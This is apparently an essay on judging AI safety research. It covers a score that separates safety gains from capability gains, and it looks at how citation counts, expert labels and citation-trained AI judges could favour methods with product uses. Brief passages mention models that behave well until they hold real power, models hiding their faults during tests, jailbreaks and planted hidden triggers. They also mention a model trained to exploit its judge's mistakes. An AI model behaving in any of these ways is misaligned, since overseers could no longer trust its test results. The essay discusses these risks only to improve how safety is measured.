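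R = dS − b × dC

Suppose b is 0.5 and a method raises safety by 10 points and capability by 6. Capability alone predicts a safety gain of 3, so R is 7. A second method raises safety by 5 points and capability by 10. Capability predicts all 5 of those points, so R is 0. A negative b, as on the sycophancy benchmark, changes the picture:

| Invented case | b | dS | dC | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety improves more than capability predicts | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
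| Safety improves exactly as capability predicts | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety holds steady although capability usually harms it | −0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Safety improves only because the model got worse at everything | −0.5 | 5 | −10 | 0 |

The third method deserves credit even though its safety score didn't change. The fourth might just damage the model in an attempt to remove knowledge about weapons.

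A benchmark that is misleading for comparing models can still work well for testing a method. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual outcomes. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.96, so differences in score between models mostly reflect differences in accuracy. But Ren and colleagues point out that the score may isolate calibration (whether a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident) when researchers use it to compare techniques on a single model.

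Many safety papers already contain most of the necessary measurements. *SEDATE* (2026), for example, compares seven models with and without its safety method on five capability benchmarks, to check that the method doesn't make them less useful. The same comparison would show whether it made them more capable. In the MASK experiments, an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one Llama 2 model by 12.2 points and that of a larger one by 8.8. Greater capability probably doesn't explain these gains, since honesty tended to fall as models grew and the instruction involved no retraining.

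The hardest number to find is b. One can estimate it by comparing models that differ in capability but not in the method under test. On *HEARSAYBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on safety from harm, which gives a b of about −0.13. Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash gives about 0.18. These models differ in more than capability, so both estimates are rough, and they have opposite signs. If b in the invented example could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, R would be clearly positive for the first method, between 5.2 and 8.8, but could be anywhere from −3 to 3 for the second.

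Errors in dS can be just as serious. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small models further on ordinary tasks and compared them with the originals. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter. The program that judged the answers marked many of these as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with committing a crime. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs.

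InstructGPT shows that R can depend heavily on the choice of capability benchmarks. It made up facts 20 percentage points less often than GPT-3 on tasks with a source text, so dS on that measure is 20. It did about as well as GPT-3 or slightly worse on standard language tests. If those tests define capability, dC is around zero or below, and with a positive b nearly all of the 20 points count as a safety gain. But customers wanted InstructGPT because it followed instructions, which such tests barely measure. Adding instruction-following to the capability score would raise dC and lower R. People who call RLHF a safety success and people who call it a capability gain could each choose a reasonable capability score that supports their view, so researchers should publish R under both scores.

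Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep following a rule to compare like with like. They say early research on image classifiers used measures that corrected for general ability, but later work moved away from them. If a safety score is popular and rises with capability, companies will be tempted to raise it by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability. That is good advice for benchmark designers, but a funder assessing a finished paper can still require the paired comparison.

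### Correlations depend on how developers built the models

shash42, a commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that the correlations may say more about the history of AI than about the benchmarks. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply, so safety and capability could rise together without one causing the other. If future developers routinely remove knowledge about weapons, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

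The data in *Safetywashing* support the objection. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) was −0.79 for base models, which haven't had chat training, and −0.31 for chat models. How developers train a model evidently changes the relationship.

adamk agreed that the correlations don't prove a causal link and might not hold for later models. The reply called them a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and suggested comparing only models built with similar techniques, or even from one family. The paired test avoids part of the problem because dS and dC come from an experiment. But b still comes from past models, and carries their history with it.

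### Safety gains that come with capability

An R of 0 means that a general capability improvement of the same size would probably have brought the same safety gain. The method can still be useful, because five fewer false answers in a hundred help a chatbot's users whether or not capability explains them.

*The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should get better as computing power grows. Its examples include debate and deliberative alignment, in which a model can spend more computation reasoning about safety rules. If such methods succeed and everyone adopts them, safety and capability will rise together, and scores on a safety benchmark will correlate highly with capability because safety research worked.

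Ren and colleagues largely accept this. adamk wrote that, ideally, researchers would find training methods that tie every safety property to capability. Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem will shrink as models improve, safety researchers should work on one that won't. They add that capability brings new dangers, as the WMDP results show, so better scores on truthfulness don't mean that overall risk has fallen.

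This is a sound way to choose future projects but can be unfair to past ones. Suppose b was 0.1 before anyone used a method and rose to 0.5 after every developer adopted it. A method with a dS of 5 and a dC of 10 would have an R of 4 using the old b but 0 using the new one, so it would lose all its credit because it was widely adopted. An evaluator should therefore estimate b from models that don't use the method.

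### Failures that no benchmark measures

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. On R-Judge, for example, a program that called every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. *Safetywashing* leaves out whole areas, such as research on hidden triggers planted in models, because they had no well-established benchmarks.

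The most worrying failures are even harder to test for. A model that behaves well until it has real power would get a high dS and a high R from a test it had no reason to fail. Ren and colleagues reply that if dangerous cases like this survive as models improve, current alignment benchmarks aren't capturing them, which is a reason to build better ones. MASK is one attempt to do so. But nobody can yet test systems far more capable than today's, and results from small models may not carry over to them.

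Some papers don't propose a training method. "Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced vocabulary, and Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem, so neither has a dS. Even the 2017 RLHF experiment would look unimpressive on this test, since Christiano and colleagues valued it mainly for the research it would make possible.

Ren and colleagues complain that safety researchers often use this kind of defence, arguing that their work will be useful later without asking whether it improves safety relative to capabilities. Their example is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. They say the term increasingly describes step-by-step feedback and better mathematics results, much as process supervision became known for its MATH scores. Their criticism is a reason to check whether the promised work was ever done, but not to give a foundational paper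 a score of zero. One could test the methods later developed from the paper, though how much credit it deserves for them would depend on whether others would have developed them anyway.

### Using the test alongside a citation split

The paired test can reveal mistakes that come from judging a technique by its citation split. If a small group of safety researchers keeps citing its own technique, the safety-citing share will be high, but an R near zero on several models would suggest that the technique adds little. Conversely, a hospital's paper on making its medical chatbot safer may not count as a safety citation, but comparing the chatbot with and without RLHF could show a large benefit.

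The citation split shows which kinds of models to test. If most of the papers that use InstructGPT's procedure train models for customer service, a result from a model trained to refuse weapons requests is weak evidence of the procedure's effect in typical use. Multiplying R by the number of citations would still be a mistake, because a method's effect can differ from model to model and many citing papers never use the method.

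A team could learn much more about who uses RLHF and what the training does by labeling 1,000 papers that cite InstructGPT and running the paired test on a dozen current models. These steps wouldn't show how much investment ChatGPT attracted, how companies use RLHF in unpublished work, or how much later all of this would have happened without the 2017 paper.

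## What happens when citation counts guide funding or train AI to judge research

A funder can look up a citation count in seconds, but sorting the citations by purpose or training models with and without a paper's method takes far longer. Funders also have few other ready-made signs that a safety result is sound.

### Why counts are tempting

Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and a benchmark score is reasonable evidence of that. Safety researchers often have to show that a system won't do something, even on rare occasions or when someone provokes it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that this is hard to check because nobody can ethically cause a catastrophe to find out whether a safeguard works, and a model may hide its faults during a test.

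In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited independent verification of its central claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break the system, although nine discussed their limitations in some detail.

With only ten papers in the pilot, the true share of alignment papers that cite such verification could be as high as 27.8%. Navaie also judged the papers alone, and a larger study with a second reader is under way. The test was hard to pass, because other teams usually replicate a result after publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. The pilot is therefore better evidence that outside checks are uncommon before publication than that they never happen afterward.

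There is little public evidence that safety funders choose grants by citation count. The clearest documented case is the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database. Its compilers listed citation counts partly to help donors, but could not use them to decide which borderline papers mattered for safety. Training programmes have less reason to use counts, since most applicants have few citations. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with safety researchers, tests some applicants' judgement by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of the roughly 600 applicants at that stage took the test for the summer 2026 cohort.

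People who build AI systems to judge research have used citations much more openly. They need many examples of better and worse work, and millions of papers already have citation counts. *TastyBench* (2025), by Parv Mahajan and two colleagues, tested whether models could predict how fast a paper gains citations. It used that speed as a measure of "research taste", a researcher's judgement in choosing projects. The models did badly, and the team suspected that the measure was flawed. The team's example of a good project was one that accelerates AI progress, which a funder worried about capability spillover might want to avoid.

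### A judge trained on 720,341 pairs of papers

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train AI to judge research. They defined a paper's potential impact as its total expected citations over all future years. Their training data came from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date, and labelled the more-cited paper in each pair as the better one. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count.

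This left 720,341 pairs. Physics supplied 83% of them and computer science 10%, or 75,530 pairs.

The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing and picks one. For each pair it produces several answers. An answer earns

reward = 1 if it picks the more-cited paper, and 0 otherwise

and the training algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same pair:

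advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose six of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight are right, the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, limits how far the judge can change.

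A second model learns to propose ideas. It reads a paper's title and abstract and writes several ideas for follow-up research, and the judge compares every idea with every other. If there are G ideas,

reward for an idea = number of other ideas it beats / (G − 1)

An idea that beats five of its seven rivals scores 5/7, or 0.71. This closely resembles RLHF, except that a judge trained on citations replaces the reward model trained on human choices.

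The most accurate judge has 30 billion parameters. Training improved its accuracy on every test:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, all fields | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, computer science only | Part of the 1,000 | 73.4% | 83.5% |
| Citations to papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
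| Attention online, in the news and elsewhere | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

An answer counted only if the judge picked the right paper with the two papers shown in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored slightly lower than the specialised judge overall (81.6%) but higher in computer science (87.5%), the field closest to AI safety.

The tests on 2025 papers and on other measures are good evidence that the judge learned something general about what researchers like. Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so famous names and fashionable topics can't explain all the improvement.

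However, most of the comparisons were easy. In the main test, the winner had at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many. The ICLR pairs came from the extremes of the reviewers' ratings, with a typical gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A funder usually has to choose among proposals that are all fairly good, and these tests show much less about choices like these. The 2025 papers also had at most 19 months to collect citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers are slow to attract them.

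The evidence on new ideas is weaker. Tong and colleagues trained the larger of their two idea-writing models using a smaller judge, a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned from citations. The trained model beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, according to a majority vote of three other language models. When they repeated the training using the same judge without its citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. Nobody has carried out the proposed research to see whether it works.

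### Why matching by field and date doesn't remove spillover

Pairing papers in this way is a form of field normalisation, which adjusts citation counts for what is usual in a paper's field and year. It stops the judge from rating a machine-learning paper above one on number theory just because machine-learning researchers publish and cite more. But spillover creates citation differences between papers in the same field and year, so pairing doesn't remove its effect from the labels.

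Tong and colleagues divided computer science into categories such as machine learning, language processing, and computers and society, but had no category for AI safety. A paper on RLHF for language models can therefore be paired with a paper meant only to improve a chatbot, and the label will show which has more citations. It can also be paired with another safety paper whose method no company adopted. InstructGPT and the theorem on reward gaming by Skalse and colleagues both appeared in 2022. If they were paired, the label would mark InstructGPT as better research because it has about 19,000 more citations.

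Each label records only which paper in a pair has more citations, so InstructGPT's enormous lead would count no more than a lead of 30 citations to 20. That limits the influence of any one famous paper. But the rule that excludes pairs with similar counts gives papers with widely adopted methods more influence as a group. It discards a pair of specialist safety papers with 25 and 18 citations, but keeps almost any pair in which only one method spread to industry.

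Tong and colleagues did not report separate results for safety research, so how their judge would rate it can only be inferred from the training method. The judge's input is limited to titles, abstracts and dates. It has to learn which kinds of description go with high citation counts, and useful general methods get more citations in every field where people have checked. In one example, the 30-billion-parameter judge correctly ranked a new algorithm for training language models above a technique for generating training data. Its written reasoning included practical relevance as a factor, along with a prediction that optimisation algorithms would stay useful for longer. Such reasoning would also favour a safety idea that improves products over a theorem or a test for a rare failure.

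Even a slight preference could matter once the judge trains another model. Imagine eight ideas that are equally good for safety, four of which could also improve a product. Suppose the judge picks an idea with a product use over one without it 60% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random. The expected rewards are then

with a product use: (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6) / 7 = 0.56

without one: (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4) / 7 = 0.44

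Over thousands of rounds, training would push the model towards ideas with product uses. If researchers then worked on those ideas, companies adopted the results and others cited them, the new citation counts would seem to confirm the judge's ratings. Training too hard against the judge could also produce ideas that exploit its mistakes, as happened when Stiennon and colleagues did this with their reward model.

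The effect might be smaller than this, or mixed with others. *Agentic Misalignment* became highly cited without improving any product, so a judge might also learn to score alarming experiments highly. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that a safety method has to be practical may welcome some preference for useful ideas. But the judge would give the same reward to a method that protects users as to one that only pleases them.

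### When AI systems choose what to cite

As AI systems write more of the scientific literature, which papers they tend to cite will affect citation counts. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* with 120 papers on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They gave 11 models from three companies random sets of 30 papers and had them write short reviews or opinion pieces citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

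The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from a model with no preferences. Models from different companies tended to favour the same papers almost as much as models from the same company did, and even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts showed no such shared preference when they chose from some of the same sets, but one of them made most of the choices, so the comparison shows more about the models than about experts in general. All the papers were on one topic, and in early trials without a limit on citations, the models cited most of the papers they were given and showed no clear favourites.

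In actual use, however, one AI research assistant concentrated its citations less on the most-cited papers than human authors did. Ai2 compared the citations in reports by its assistant, Asta, with those in papers published during the same months of 2025. In a corrected analysis from November 2026, the most-cited 1% of papers received 10.4% of Asta's citations and 23.2% of those in the human-written papers. One possible reason is that human authors habitually cite a few classic works, whereas Asta cites a paper only if it helps to answer the user's question.

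The two results are compatible because Asta answers widely varying questions using a huge database, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues offered every model the same small collection. Asta's citations were more evenly spread, but InstructGPT was still its fifth most-cited paper. A literature that AI systems helped to write would be a less independent source of labels for training an AI judge, especially if the systems that write and judge favor the same kinds of work. Ai2 also warns that its counts would lose their meaning if researchers began writing papers to attract citations from AI.

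### Asking safety researchers to choose

Expert judgement is the most obvious alternative to citation counts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four people reading each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

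The first scores were nearly useless as labels. When one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the first researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that human researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

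The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The models failed partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it came from, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

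These labels have an advantage over citations, because a researcher can prefer a proposal that no company would use. But they record opinions about plans, and nobody knows which of the plans would have reduced risk. The ten researchers came from two organisations and may overlook the same things. Many of their disagreements were about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance against feasibility, and discussion can't always settle such questions. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

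Expert labels are also scarce. TASTE has 92 pairs, while Tong and colleagues had more than 75,000 in computer science alone. For now, TASTE is therefore far more suitable for testing a judge than for training one.

### Learning from journals, later research and experiments

Journals' publication records already contain many expert decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read a short description of a study's question and theory and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. The accuracy of the best model in each of eight fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% by chance. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, while a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%.

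Gong and colleagues argue that citations are a poor label for training AI to judge research. Citations build up over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' contacts, and aren't available when reviewers decide what to accept. Journal decisions avoid the delay and come before any company has adopted a method, so a company's later use of RLHF could not have changed a reviewer's decision about the 2017 paper.

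Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journal tiers are only a stand-in for quality. The tiers also aren't independent of citations, because in seven of the eight fields the researchers checked them partly against measures of citation impact. The method would be awkward to apply to AI safety, where many papers appear only as preprints or blog posts and most of the rest go to the same few general conferences. Reviewers at those conferences may also prefer safety methods that improve performance.

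Combining several measures doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of citations. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers in six fields, none of them computer science, on seven qualities that include novelty and breadth. Citations make up 29.5% of the score and journal prestige another 15.3%. Gao and colleagues set the weights by measuring how well each quality predicted citations or journal prestige, so these two also influence the rest of the score. Several models did much better once they had tools for looking up a paper's citations and journal. Because those facts are part of the answer, the improvement is weak evidence that the models had better taste.

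*IdeaTaste* (2026), by Shanshan Zhong and colleagues, instead compares models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models see only literature from 2025 or earlier and score higher the more closely their ideas match work from 2026. This method needs no citation counts, but it rewards a model for matching the field's direction. If safety researchers moved towards topics that companies like, a model would have to propose those topics to score well.

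Experiments give the most objective answer where they are possible. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how much compute a model's experiments need to match an expert's result on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best human attempts, although the estimate is imprecise. But the tasks resemble work on improving frontier AI, and the problems are fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would choose a problem that matters for safety.

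Anthropic has similarly used safety benchmarks to guide automated researchers, which propose a fix for one known failure, train a model with it and check whether the score improves. Its researchers consider this safer than automating work that people must judge by eye, where an AI system's errors may go unnoticed. The approach requires a good benchmark, and the most worrying failures don't have one.

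### Trying labels based on safety citations

A cheaper experiment would keep the training method of Tong and colleagues but base the labels on citations from safety papers instead of all citations. Nobody appears to have tried this. If papers were paired by field and date, preferring the one with the larger share of its citations from safety papers would lower the rating of a method that spread outside safety research. Preferring the one with more safety citations would favour any widely cited method.

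A better version would also match papers by their number of citations from outside safety. Suppose two papers from the same month each have 200 outside citations, but one has 20 from safety papers and the other has 60. The label would favour the second, and popularity outside safety couldn't decide the result because it is equal for both. Very few safety papers would match InstructGPT's outside citations, so the most famous cases would mostly drop out of the training data. This is probably good, because a small error in classifying the papers that cite them could reverse the label.

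Safety citations would provide much less data than ordinary citations, but a few thousand carefully chosen pairs might be enough. Gong and colleagues trained their models on 2,094 to 5,593 examples per field. However, predicting safety citations could be harder than predicting journal tiers.

To find out whether the new labels help, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary citations and one on safety citations, and test both on TASTE. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so each score would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and only a large difference would be convincing. A more direct test would use 400 new pairs of proposals that experts consider equally valuable for safety, where only one proposal in each pair has an obvious product use. A judge with no preference would choose the proposal with the product use about half the time. If the judge trained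 on ordinary citations chose it 60% of the time, that would show a real bias, because the margin of error would be only about five points.

Counting independent research teams instead of papers would limit the influence of small groups that mainly cite one another. It would also make the labels harder to manipulate if researchers learned that funders used them.
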